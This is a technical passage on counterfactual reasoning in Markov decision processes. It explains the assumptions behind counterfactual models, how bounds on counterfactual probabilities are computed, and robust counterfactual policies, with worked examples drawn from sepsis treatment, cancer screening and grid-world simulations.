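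Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can confirm or reject the choice of causal model and that critics might call it unprincipled. They reply that analysts can build principles such as stability into the quantity they optimise. In their view, the method gives analysts the freedom and the responsibility to choose suitable criteria. That describes the situation fairly, but analysts still need a reason for the criteria they choose.

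### Assuming an order

Monotonicity, an older assumption, applies when there are only two actions and two outcomes. It holds if the action with the higher success rate never fails where the other would have succeeded. In the running example, the only answer consistent with monotonicity is the nested model's 20 per cent. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity in this setting, which is why the Gumbel-max model gave the same figure.

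Monotonicity is sometimes easy to defend. Epidemiologists have used it to study water sanitation in Kenya, for example, and clean water is unlikely to make many people ill who would have stayed well with dirty water. It is harder to defend for a drug that cures some patients and poisons others. Pearl's version specifies the better action in advance, so a trial can refute it if that action does worse on average. In Oberst and Sontag's version, the success rates determine which action counts as better, so no success rates can contradict the assumption.

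With more than two outcomes, one can order them and assume that, for any given state and action, a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) calls this noise monotonicity and uses it to divide responsibility between decision-makers. In its main example, an AI system suggests treatments and a clinician can override them. If the treatment fails and a different suggestion would have saved the patient, that could be because the other suggestion was medically better, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to act differently later.

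To separate the two explanations, they first replay the case with the different suggestion and note what the clinician would have done at each later step. They then replay it with all of the AI system's recorded suggestions, but with the clinician's actions from the first replay. Any change in the outcome is the part of the effect that passed through the clinician.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier method to all agents and to the patient's condition. In one example, a simulated sepsis patient's treatment failed after the clinician accepted a recommendation for mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise the blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with probability 82 per cent. The method attributes 37 percentage points of this to the later decisions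 of the clinician and the AI system, and 45 to changes in the patient's state.

All these figures depend on the assumed order. The four-outcome step divided the line from 0 to 1 into segments, which is exactly a noise-monotonic model, and its answer depended on the order of the segments. The order is obvious for a single scale of severity, but a sepsis patient's state combines several vital signs, and it is unclear whether low blood pressure with normal oxygen should rank above or below normal blood pressure with low oxygen. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that noise monotonicity restricts a model's counterfactuals but not the transition probabilities it can represent. A wrong order therefore cannot be detected from the data, although a different order could change both the 82 per cent and the shares of responsibility.

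### One-to-one mechanisms

When outcomes are measurements, analysts often assume that each outcome corresponds to exactly one noise value for a given state and action. Abduction then becomes simple, because the record reveals the noise exactly. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, use this assumption to search for better treatment decisions in intensive care. If g is the mechanism and g⁻¹ recovers the noise from a recorded transition, the next state in the replay is

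s′ = g( s, a, g⁻¹(s(t), a(t), s(t+1)) )

The replay is deterministic, but its result can still be wrong. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's rotation argument applies here when the noise has several dimensions. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore assume in their experiments that each component of the state, such as a single vital sign, has its own one-dimensional noise. This assumption identifies the counterfactuals as long as each patient keeps the same rank on each component under every action.

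Recent theory looks for weaker conditions that still give one counterfactual answer. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends rank preservation to outcomes with several dimensions, and acknowledges that whether ranks should persist depends on the context. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) examines what must replace the assumption that outcomes always rise with the noise. There too, two models that fit the same data agree on counterfactuals only if they also match in how they carry the same noise from one action to another.

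Developers have begun to build such assumptions into pretrained predictors. In *CAFE*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on artificial cases whose true counterfactuals they had computed. A user supplies a dataset, one individual's record and an intervention, and the network returns a probability distribution for that individual's outcome. The user does not need to know the causal graph, the diagram of which variables affect which.

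Han and colleagues trained a network only on cases from models that add noise to a function of the causes. They prove that, under this assumption, each graph that fits the data gives exactly one counterfactual outcome. The network is trained to average over these graphs, weighting each by its probability given the data and the mix of graphs used in training. On six of the seven benchmark datasets with additive noise, it had the lowest error of the eight methods tested. They also report good results on manufacturing and viticulture tasks that depart from the training assumptions.

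The distribution covers uncertainty about the graph but not about the noise mechanism. De Lara's three models of the dose trial all have the same graph, in which the dose affects the health score. Additive noise implies a score of 6.9 for Alice, so a network that had learned its training assumptions perfectly would output 6.9 with near certainty. Its confidence would not be evidence against the other two models, because its training excluded them.

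### When the record stops informing the replay

The Gumbel-max model has a further problem when a replay covers several steps. Its noise has a separate component for every possible next state, and a recorded transition gives information only about the components for states that had a nonzero probability of following the recorded state and action. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* shows that if none of the next states open to the replayed patient could have followed the recorded state and action, the replay uses the MDP's ordinary transition probabilities, as if that step had not been recorded.

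For example, a patient's blood sugar rises after a dose of insulin, which is unusual. Gumbel numbers that fit this record make the same next state much more likely in the replay, so the replay reflects the patient's unusual response wherever that state is still reachable. Once the replayed patient has moved too far away to reach it, the response no longer affects the result. The output is then a forecast for any patient in the same state, even though it still looks like a statement about this patient.

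This loss of influence results from the assumed mechanism. In a model with ordered segments, a single number U determines the next state from every possible current state, so a recorded transition remains informative however far the replay has diverged from the recorded trajectory.

The researchers propose restricting which states the replay can reach. An observed path has one-step influence on a state and action in the replay if at least one of their possible next states could also have followed the recorded state and action at that time. Requiring this at every step can leave almost no alternatives to the observed path. The researchers therefore relax it to k-step influence, which requires only that the replay can reach a state and action meeting the one-step condition within k steps. Their algorithm removes the states that fail this test, along with every action that might lead to them,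 and then searches for the best policy among the remaining states and actions. A larger k allows the replay to differ more from the observed path.

The restriction can greatly reduce the achievable reward. In one test, an agent crossing a four-by-four grid entered a dangerous square at the third step. The square had a penalty of 100, and the goal had a reward of 100. With k at 6 or below, the search found no improvement because every permitted replay led back to the danger, but with k at 7 or above, it found a route to the goal with the highest possible value. For a simulated sepsis patient who neither died nor left hospital, a k of 3 was enough to reach the best value, but a patient on a catastrophic path needed a much larger k.

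The third test was an epidemic with one infected person, nine susceptible people and 20 vaccines, in which the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Moderate values of k allowed replays with far fewer infections. But the simplest way to stop the epidemic was to vaccinate the one infected person at the start, and the replays allowed this only when the researchers removed the restriction entirely. The transition probabilities alone are enough to show that this action would be a good choice in the next outbreak. In the restricted replays, the record does affect the results, but the size and direction of its effect still depend on the Gumbel-max assumption.

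## How are bounds on a counterfactual computed?

An analyst can report the lowest and highest answers across all compatible mechanisms rather than choosing one mechanism. Researchers call this partial identification. There are infinitely many compatible mechanisms, so the analyst can't check each one and has to find the range with algebra or an optimisation program.

### Two actions and two outcomes

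In the running example, let p0 be the success rate of action 0 and p1 that of action 1. The unknown is x, the probability that only action 1 would succeed. The two success rates limit x in four ways:

- x cannot be negative.
- x cannot exceed p1, because action 1 succeeds in all of these cases.
- x cannot exceed 1 − p0, because action 0 fails in all of them.
- x is at least p1 − p0, because at most p0 of action 1's successes can fall where action 0 would succeed too.

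Given that action 0 failed, the chance that action 1 would have succeeded is x/(1 − p0). It therefore lies between

max(0, (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)) and min(1, p1/(1 − p0))

With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the lower bound is 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent. The upper bound is 100 per cent, because 0.6/0.5 is more than 1. The nested model gives the lower bound, the offset model gives the upper bound, and blends of the two give every value in between. The bounds are therefore tight, which means that any narrower range would leave out a compatible model.

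The width of the range depends heavily on how common the recorded outcome was. In the hard conditions of the earlier sensor example, where action 0 fails 90 per cent of the time, the range was 11 to 22 per cent. If action 0 fails 10 per cent of the time and action 1 succeeds half the time, the range is 0 to 100 per cent. A rare failure occurs under a small set of noise values, and the success rates do not determine whether action 1 works for those values. This is unfortunate because people often most want to explain rare failures.

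Balke and Pearl turned problems of this kind into linear programs in 1994. Tian and Pearl then used Balke's program to obtain tight bounds for two actions and two outcomes, according to *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022).

### Combining trials with other records

Tian and Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) that combining experiments with records of what people chose to do can narrow the bounds on a counterfactual.

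Suppose an experienced operator who can see the conditions also makes many attempts, picking each action half the time and succeeding on 90 per cent of attempts with each. On their own, these records misleadingly suggest that action 0 works 90 per cent of the time. But whenever the operator succeeds, at least one of the two actions works, so this is true of at least 90 per cent of attempts. The trials show that action 0 works on only 50 per cent. Therefore, action 1 works and action 0 fails on at least 40 per cent of attempts.

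This raises the minimum of x from 0.1 to 0.4. For a trial in which action 0 failed, the chance that action 1 would have succeeded is now between 80 and 100 per cent, which rules out both the nested and the independent model. The argument holds only if the operator and the trials face the same mix of conditions and each action works equally well no matter who chooses it.

Tian and Pearl's full bounds use every such comparison. If s is the operator's overall success rate, x is at least the largest of 0, p1 − p0, s − p0 and p1 − s. It is at most the smallest of these four quantities:

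- p1
- 1 − p0
- the share of the operator's attempts that were successes with action 1 or failures with action 0
- p1 − p0, plus the share that were failures with action 1 or successes with action 0

The third quantity is a limit because an attempt on which only action 1 works must appear in the operator's records as a success with action 1 or a failure with action 0. Attempts on which only action 0 works must appear as successes with action 0 or failures with action 1. Their share of all attempts is always x − (p1 − p0), and it can't exceed the combined share of those two kinds of record, which gives the last limit.

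The operator's records help only because the operator knew something that the records omit. If the operator had chosen by coin toss, the records would add nothing to the trials. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) lists the absence of such hidden confounding as a condition for the combined bounds, but the bounds hold without this condition, and when it is met the operator's records are redundant.

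Information recorded before each attempt can also lower the upper bound. In the sensor example, exactly 10 per cent of easy attempts and 10 to 20 per cent of hard ones would succeed only with action 1. Easy and hard attempts are equally common, so x, the share across all attempts, is between 0.10 and 0.15. Even if the sensor reading for the failed attempt is lost, the chance that action 1 would have succeeded is between 20 and 30 per cent, rather than between 20 and 100 per cent.

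The gain from grouping patients by recorded characteristics can be smaller on real data. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Kuroki and Cai bounded the share of patients for whom treatment made the difference. Grouping lowered the upper bound from 23.7 to 16.8 per cent, but the lower bound stayed at zero.

### Listing every possible response

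Working out the bounds by hand becomes impractical as the number of states and outcomes grows. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim made the procedure systematic with what they call canonical models. The noise in a real system could be almost anything, such as a patient's genes or the state of a distant server, but it affects an MDP's next state only by determining which state would follow each action in each state. If two noise values produce the same next state for every state and action, an analyst can merge them without changing any answer.

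This leaves a finite list of complete response tables. Each table gives one next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model is then a set of probabilities, one for each table, that add up to 1. The running example has four tables, one for each combination of success and failure under the two actions, and x is the probability of one of them.

To bound a counterfactual, a computer searches over the weights:

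- It minimises, and then maximises, the total weight of the tables that contain both the recorded transition and the transition in question.
- For every s, a and s′, the tables that lead from state s under action a to state s′ must have total weight P(s′ | s, a).
- No weight may be negative.

The bounds are the two results divided by the probability of the recorded transition. The goal and the constraints are all sums of weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Any blend of two compatible sets of weights is also compatible, so every value between the bounds is possible.

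*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives an example with three states and one action. From state 0, the system moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Once in state 2, it stays there. The observed move was from state 0 to state 1, and the question is where the system would have gone if it had been in state 1 instead of state 0.

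There are 3³ = 27 response tables, but only six can have positive weight because the others contain impossible moves. Two sets of weights reproduce all the transition probabilities and give opposite answers:

| Next state from state 0 | Next state from state 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 (recorded) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 (recorded) | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
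| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under model A, the system would certainly have moved from state 1 to state 0, and under model B it would certainly have moved to state 2. The probability of each move therefore has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 100 per cent.

The bounds are hard to compute because there are so many tables. An MDP with S states and A actions has S^(S × A) of them. Adding a second action to the example raises the number from 27 to 729. A four-by-four grid with four possible moves has 16⁶⁴ tables, a number with 78 digits.

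Other causal structures can be harder still, because when a question involves several independent sources of noise, their weights multiply and the linear program becomes a polynomial one. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, so the running time of any known exact method can grow exponentially. Their method needs only the order of events that the question implies, not a causal graph, and it merges response tables that agree on both the data and the question. This approach keeps the program linear, but they acknowledge that a known graph usually gives narrower bounds.

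### Formulas for Markov decision processes

Lally and colleagues prove that for an MDP without hidden confounders, a formula can replace the linear program. It uses the ordinary probabilities of the recorded transition, q, and of the transition in question, p. Its form depends on how the replay's state and action compare with the recorded ones.

If they are the same, the recorded next state has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. If the two have no possible next state in common, the counterfactual probability lies between

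max(0, (p − (1 − q))/q) and min(1, p/q)

In the proof, the noise values that produce the recorded transition have total probability q, and those that produce the transition in question have total probability p. The overlap between the two sets has probability at most the smaller of p and q. It has probability at least p + q − 1 when that is positive, because the two sets together cannot have probability above 1. Dividing these limits by q gives the formula.

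Lally and colleagues then show by induction that a model with this overlap can also match every other transition probability in the MDP. They add the other state-action pairs one at a time, keeping the probabilities already matched. In the running example, q is 0.5 and p is 0.6, and the formula again gives bounds of 20 and 100 per cent. Without further assumptions, the formula holds for every state-action pair other than the recorded one, and it agrees with Li and Pearl's more general bounds.

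When the two sets of possible next states overlap, Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, which they introduce, is counterfactual monotonicity. It has two parts:

- The recorded next state must be at least as likely in the replay as it ordinarily is from the replay's state and action.
- A next state that was possible in the recorded case but did not occur must be no more likely in the replay than it ordinarily is.

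The upper bounds are then as follows, where p* is the ordinary probability of the recorded next state from the replay's state and action.

| Next state in the replay | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| The recorded next state | min(1, p*/q) |
| One that stability rules out | 0 |
| Any other that was possible in the recorded case | p |
| One that was impossible in the recorded case | min(1 − p*, p/q) |

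The lower bounds follow because the probabilities must add up to 1. Each next state's probability must be at least 1 minus the sum of the other states' upper bounds. The recorded next state's probability must also be at least p*.

In the running example, the recorded outcome was failure. Action 1 ordinarily fails with probability 0.4, so it would have failed with probability at most 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent, and succeeded with probability at least 20 per cent. Success was possible under action 0 but did not occur, so its probability under action 1 cannot rise above the ordinary 60 per cent. The next table applies the same formulas to the earlier examples.

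| Example | Outcome in question | No assumptions | Stability and monotonicity | Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Action 1 succeeds | 20 to 100% | 20 to 60% | 20% |
| Four-outcome step | Outcome 4 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 50% | 23% |
| Three-state example | Move from state 1 to state 2 | 0 to 100% | 60% | 65% |

### What the added assumptions exclude

In the three-state example, monotonicity alone shrinks the range from the widest possible to a single value, since stability rules out nothing here. From state 1, the system can go only to state 0 or state 2. Both were possible in the recorded case and neither occurred, so under monotonicity their probabilities cannot rise above their ordinary values of 0.4 and 0.6. The two must add up to 1, so neither can fall below its ordinary value.

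Monotonicity also excludes the Gumbel-max model, which gives 35 and 65 per cent. When state 1 wins the contest from state 0, the Gumbel numbers of states 0 and 2 must both have been low enough to lose. This removes many of the high numbers that let the less likely state win, so state 2 wins more often than usual. Lally and colleagues consider the result unreasonable because, in the record, the system could have gone to state 2 but did not.

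Another intuition is also plausible. Suppose the three states are mild, moderate and severe illness, and a patient with a higher noise value never does better than one with a lower value. This is the model with ordered segments. The recorded move from state 0 to state 1 places the noise between 0.3 and 0.7, and from state 1 a value below 0.4 leads to state 0. From state 1, the patient would therefore have moved to state 0 with probability 25 per cent and to state 2 with probability 75 per cent. This model fits the data as well as any other, but monotonicity excludes it too.

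The exact answer of 40 and 60 per cent is the same as the ordinary transition probabilities. Monotonicity forces this result whenever the recorded next state cannot occur in the replay and every next state that can occur there was also possible in the recorded case. An analyst who sees a single value instead of a range might think the record was very informative, when monotonicity has made it irrelevant.

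In the running example, the assumption caps the chance that action 1 would have succeeded at 60 per cent, so a failure with action 0 can never count as evidence for action 1. That is wrong if one action suits wet ground and the other dry ground, because a failure with the dry-ground action suggests that the ground was wet. Lally and colleagues say analysts should drop either assumption if an expert finds it unsuitable, and they give formulas for those cases.

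The formulas apply stability only to the recorded transition, whereas Oberst and Sontag's condition covers every possible record. In the running example, the full condition leaves only the nested model's 20 per cent, but the formulas allow anything up to 60 per cent. The formulas therefore admit models that violate the full condition, while monotonicity can exclude the Gumbel-max model even though it satisfies that condition.

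### How wide the ranges are

Lally and colleagues measured the average width of the bounds in five environments, using 20 recorded paths in each. A width of 1 means the bounds run from 0 to 100 per cent. GridWorld and Frozen Lake are navigation tasks, and moves in GridWorld are less reliable when p is lower.

| Environment | No assumptions | Stability only | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
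| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

The ranges are narrow where actions usually have their intended effect and wide where they do not, which is consistent with the formula. If the recorded transition was almost certain, q is close to 1, so both bounds are close to p.

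The assumptions that settled the three-state example reduce the average width of the bounds by only about 15 per cent in the less reliable GridWorld, and by almost nothing in the sepsis simulator. Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions do not exclude too many causal models. The averages are weak evidence for this, because they can change little even when the bounds on a few transitions change drastically. They also leave out transitions with an upper bound of zero, so if stability rules out a transition that previously had a range of 0 to 100 per cent, that transition may drop out of the average instead of lowering it.

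A small average width can also be misleading when a replay covers many steps. Lally and colleagues warn that loose bounds quickly compound. For example, if a patient's chance of surviving each of ten steps is between 90 and 100 per cent, the chance of surviving all ten is between 35 and 100 per cent.

The formulas are fast to compute. Computing all the ranges for the less reliable GridWorld took a third of a second, compared with 55 seconds for the Gumbel-max model, which needs repeated random sampling. For sepsis, the formulas took about 11 minutes and the Gumbel-max model about 49. This speed makes it practical to plan for the worst case within the ranges. However, the formulas assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

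### Would earlier scans have saved the patient?

In the case of the insurer that refused to pay for scans, nobody knows when the patient's cancer began or how it developed, so Haugh and Singal had to compute bounds without that information. They bounded the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that she would have lived with full coverage, given everything in her record.

Their model divides time into six-month periods. In each period, the patient is healthy, recovered, dead, or in one of four cancer states, in which the cancer is either in situ (confined to where it began) or invasive, and either diagnosed or undiagnosed. Haugh and Singal took the probabilities from US cancer statistics and earlier studies. A scan finds 80 per cent of cancers. Invasive cancer kills 15.5 per cent of undiagnosed patients per period, and 1.1 per cent of those receiving treatment.

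The method has three steps:

1. Draw 100 possible histories of the hidden disease, in proportion to their probability given the record.
2. For each history, write the probability of death under full screening in terms of the unknown response probabilities.
3. Find the compatible response probabilities that make the average chance of survival as low as possible, and then as high as possible.

The response probabilities multiply from one period to the next, so the last step is a polynomial program and needs a more powerful solver than a linear one. The disease alone would have 7⁴⁹ response tables, which is more than 10⁴¹. But most combinations of disease state and scan result cannot occur, and each of the rest can lead to at most three next states. For a later version of the study, Haugh and Singal (2026, *Frontiers in Operations*) calculate that this leaves 15,552 tables.

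They applied the method to two invented records. In one, the patient had a clear scan, went without scans for the rest of her life and died with undiagnosed invasive cancer. Her chance of survival under full screening was always above 85 per cent. It was between 87 and 99 per cent if she died in the fifth period, and between 89 and 99 per cent if she died in the tenth.

The bound for a single transition helps explain why these figures are so high. The recorded death had a probability of 15.5 per cent, and treatment would have reduced the risk in that period to 1.1 per cent. Even with the greatest possible overlap, a treated patient would have died in at most 1.1/15.5, or about 7 per cent, of the cases that fit the recorded death. The overall minimum is lower because scans can miss a tumour and treatment can fail in an earlier period.

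In the other record, the insurer resumed coverage one period before the patient died. A scan then found invasive cancer, and she received treatment. The lower bound is close to zero in this case. Under treatment, her risk of dying in that period was only about 1 per cent, and it would have been similar if treatment had started sooner. The data are therefore consistent with a model in which the same cancer would have killed her even with earlier treatment. Haugh and Singal describe such a cancer as aggressive.

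The first claimant would meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" and win under every model that Haugh and Singal consider. In the second case, the outcome could depend heavily on the assumed mechanism.

Added assumptions narrow the range in both cases. In the first, stability cuts the gap between the bounds from about 10 percentage points to 5, and pathwise monotonicity, which rules out harm from the better policy, cuts it to about 1. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from a fall in the upper bound. In the second case, Haugh and Singal report that the bounds are loose without these assumptions and much tighter under either one.

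Assuming that screening cannot hurt lowers the highest possible chance that it would have helped, because the assumption excludes models in which the scan itself prevents cancer. One of the constraints that Haugh and Singal list for the later version, for example, requires that a healthy woman who developed cancer in a period without a scan would also have developed it if she had been scanned and found healthy. The excluded models fit the data, but no doctor would take them seriously, so the assumption has a medical justification.

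Haugh and Singal also calculated the chance of survival if an analyst skips abduction and simulates a patient with full coverage. It is close to 100 per cent, because few women die of breast cancer within any five-year period. This figure can lie outside the bounds, in which case no model in the class they search would give it for this patient.

The original program ran out of memory beyond ten periods. To extend it to 100, Haugh and Singal kept only the joint probabilities of each pair of responses and dropped the requirement that they fit together into complete tables. This can allow impossible combinations, such as responses X and Y always agreeing, and Y and Z always agreeing, while X and Z always differ. Each pair is possible on its own, but no table can contain all three. The extra combinations can only widen the range, so the bounds remain valid. With ten periods, the upper bound rose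 only from 98.99 to 99.04 per cent, and the calculation for 100 periods took about three hours.

These bounds do not cover every causal model that fits the data. Haugh and Singal assume that the noise in each period is independent of the noise in every other, and they acknowledge that models without this independence can also be compatible with the same probabilities. The restriction could matter for cancer, because a tumour that grew unusually fast in one period might well have grown fast in the next, whether or not anybody had found it. The search excludes mechanisms in which noise carries over in this way, and including them could widen the bounds.

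## Can an agent learn safely from its past using only bounds?

An agent that has bounds on every transition probability still has to work out which actions would have been better. At each step of a replay, each transition has a range of possible probabilities, and the ranges at later steps affect which early action looks best. Lally and colleagues search for the policy with the highest expected reward in the least favourable model compatible with these ranges. They call it a robust counterfactual policy.

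### Planning for the worst case

In an interval MDP, each transition has a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single value. For a replay, Lally and colleagues build an interval version of the counterfactual MDP described earlier. They take the recorded transitions one at a time and compute the bounds for every state and action at that step.

They solve it by pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the record. The value of state s at step t is

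V(s, t) = max_a min_P [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) V(s′, t + 1) ]

where P can be any probability distribution over next states that respects the bounds for s and a at that step. After the last step, the value is zero. The minimum is easy to find. Every next state first receives its lower bound. The remaining probability goes to the next state with the lowest value until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the state with the next lowest value, and so on.

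The paper includes an example with three states, worth 0, 2 and 1. An agent in state 0 took action 0 and stayed there. Suppose the episode ends after one more reward.

| Next state | Worth | Action 0, ordinarily | Action 1, ordinarily | Action 0 in the replay | Action 1 in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recorded) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.18 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.82 |

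With action 0, the replay stays in state 0 and gets no reward. With action 1, the lower bounds account for 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38 of the probability. In the worst case, the remaining 0.62 all goes to state 0, the lowest-value state, raising its probability to the upper bound of 0.8. The worst-case value of action 1 is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the robust policy chooses action 1.

On its next attempt, however, the agent should take action 0. With the ordinary probabilities, action 0 earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 on average, and action 1 earns 1.02. Action 1 is better in the replay because the noise on that occasion made action 0 fail, but the next attempt will have fresh noise. An agent that adopted its robust counterfactual policy as a rule for the future would do worse here, even though the bounds are correct. Lally and colleagues present such replays as explanations of how a policy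 could be improved. The replay shows which decision could have changed this outcome, but anyone who wants to change the policy also has to check the ordinary probabilities.

The method is safe in the narrower sense that the robust policy's worst case is never below the recorded reward. Repeating all the recorded actions reproduces the recorded path in every compatible model, so the search can always fall back on a policy that gets exactly the recorded reward. The same property makes the method cautious. It departs from a moderately good path only if the change would raise the expected reward in every compatible model, so it tends to find improvements mainly in records of serious failures.

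### How much the robust policy gains

Lally and colleagues compared robust policies with policies computed from the Gumbel-max model in five simulated environments:

- GridWorld is a four-by-four grid with a goal worth 100 and a dangerous square that costs 100. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability p, and the researchers tried p = 0.9 and p = 0.4.
- Frozen Lake is a similar grid with several holes.
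- In Aircraft, the agent changes altitude to avoid an oncoming plane.
- In Sepsis, the agent switches three treatments on and off, and the rewards run from −1000 for death to 1000 for discharge.

In each environment, they generated 100 paths with a random policy. For each path, they computed both policies and scored each policy under whichever model within the bounds was worst for it. The table gives the averages. The last column comes from an appendix that repeats the calculation for the robust policy on another 100 paths, without assuming stability or monotonicity.

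| Environment | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy | Robust policy, no added assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 346 | 304 | 332 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | −81.4 | −230 | −102 |
| Sepsis | 1660 | −85.4 | 1630 |
| Frozen Lake | 37.3 | 2.56 | 32.8 |
| Aircraft | −99.0 | −221 | −187 |

The robust policy could not have done worse than the others in this comparison, because pessimistic value iteration finds the highest worst-case reward that any policy can achieve within the bounds, and the test scored policies by their worst-case reward. Lally and colleagues report that all five differences are statistically significant, but the sizes of the differences are more informative than their direction. They show how much a policy designed for one mechanism can lose if another is true. In Sepsis, the average loss is more than 1,700 points.

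### Is the comparison fair to the Gumbel-max model?

The earlier three-state example showed that monotonicity can exclude the Gumbel-max model, so the test may have scored the Gumbel-max policy only in models that differ from the one it was designed for. The appendix results help answer this objection because they use the set of models without added assumptions, which always includes the Gumbel-max model.

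In four of the five environments, the robust policy's worst case hardly changes when Lally and colleagues drop the assumptions. The example with states worth 0, 2 and 1 shows how this can happen. Without the assumptions, the worst case for action 1 remains 0.2, while the best case rises from 0.82 to 2 because the probability of moving to state 1 can then be as high as 1.

Aircraft is the exception. On the appendix's paths, the worst-case reward falls from −104 with both assumptions to −187 with neither, even though the assumptions barely changed the average width of the Aircraft bounds. Lally and colleagues suspect that monotonicity narrows the bounds on some moves into final states, such as a collision.

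Even without the assumptions, every robust score remains above the Gumbel-max policy's original score. This comparison favors the Gumbel-max policy, because it was scored against the smaller set of models, and enlarging the set can't raise its worst case. Excluding the Gumbel-max model therefore doesn't explain the result. Still, if the Gumbel-max model were true, the policy designed for it would do at least as well as any other.

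Lally and colleagues also compared the policies' average results. In each environment, they chose a path that was slightly worse than optimal, one that narrowly avoided disaster, and one that ended in disaster. They drew 200 models at random from within the bounds and ran each policy 10,000 times in every model.

In the less reliable GridWorld, the robust policy kept to the record on the first two paths because it could not guarantee an improvement. The Gumbel-max policy departed from the record and sometimes earned more, but after the narrow escape its lowest total was −598, compared with 14 for the robust policy. On the disastrous path, both policies had to depart from the record, and each had a lowest total of −698.

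In other cases, the robust policy's caution led to worse results. In the more reliable GridWorld, it typically took one more step to reach the goal after the narrow escape. For the sepsis patient whose recorded treatment ended in disaster, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, although neither policy reliably improved on the recorded treatment. But the robust policy did much better for the patient whose treatment had been slightly worse than optimal.

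The published table gives this last patient's lowest totals as −5980 under the robust policy and 8000 under the Gumbel-max policy. The second figure is probably missing a minus sign, because according to the text the robust policy had the better lowest total. The averages also depend on drawing models uniformly from within the bounds. No data can show that compatible models are equally likely, so drawing them differently could change which policy does better on average.

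### Adding the uncertainty from limited data

These experiments use the simulators' exact transition probabilities, which a hospital would not have. In a second paper, from October 2026, Lally and colleagues estimate the probabilities from recorded paths. For each state and action, they count how often each next state followed and compute a confidence interval for its probability by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. For 90 per cent confidence that all the intervals are correct at once, they divide the allowed 10 per cent chance of error equally among the uncertain transitions. With 50 uncertain transitions, for example, each interval needs 99.8 per cent confidence.

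The counterfactual bounds must then cover every MDP within these intervals. In the running example, 400 trials of each action would give its success rate to within about 0.05, at 95 per cent confidence. Actions 0 and 1 might then each fail 45 per cent of the time. They could fail on the same occasions, so the lower bound on the chance that action 1 would have succeeded where action 0 failed drops from 20 per cent to zero. With 10,000 trials of each action, the margin shrinks to about 0.01 and the lower bound rises to 16 per cent. Further trials bring it closer to 20 per cent but cannot raise it above that.

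Lally and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain all the true transition probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the new ranges contain all the true counterfactual probabilities with at least the same confidence. This is because the counterfactual bounds are valid for every MDP within the intervals, so they can be wrong only if the intervals do not contain the true MDP. The guarantee also requires the stability and monotonicity assumptions to be true, unless the analyst drops them. The 90 per cent does not account for the chance that they are false.

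To check the method, they took an optimal GridWorld policy and 100 paths recorded under a worse one. For each path, they computed the lowest and highest expected reward that the optimal policy would have earned in the replay, then averaged the lowest values and the highest values separately. The policy's true expected reward should lie between the two averages.

| Simulated paths used to estimate the MDP | p = 0.9 (true value 333) | p = 0.4 (true value −40.1) |
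|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 to 398 | −284 to 144 |
| 100,000 | 228 to 392 | −232 to 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 to 389 | −221 to 119 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 to 387 | −192 to 102 |

All the ranges contain the true value, and they narrow as the data increase. With p = 0.9, the range is 215 points wide after 10,000 paths and would still be 138 points wide with unlimited data, so in this test more data could remove only about a third of that uncertainty.

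Lally and colleagues also compared the policies themselves. They estimated the MDP from 100,000 paths, computed robust policies from the estimate, and measured their worst-case performance under the exact probabilities. They gave the Gumbel-max method the same intervals, so it also accounted for limited data.

| Environment | Robust, exact probabilities | Robust, estimated probabilities | Gumbel-max, estimated probabilities |
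|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.80 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

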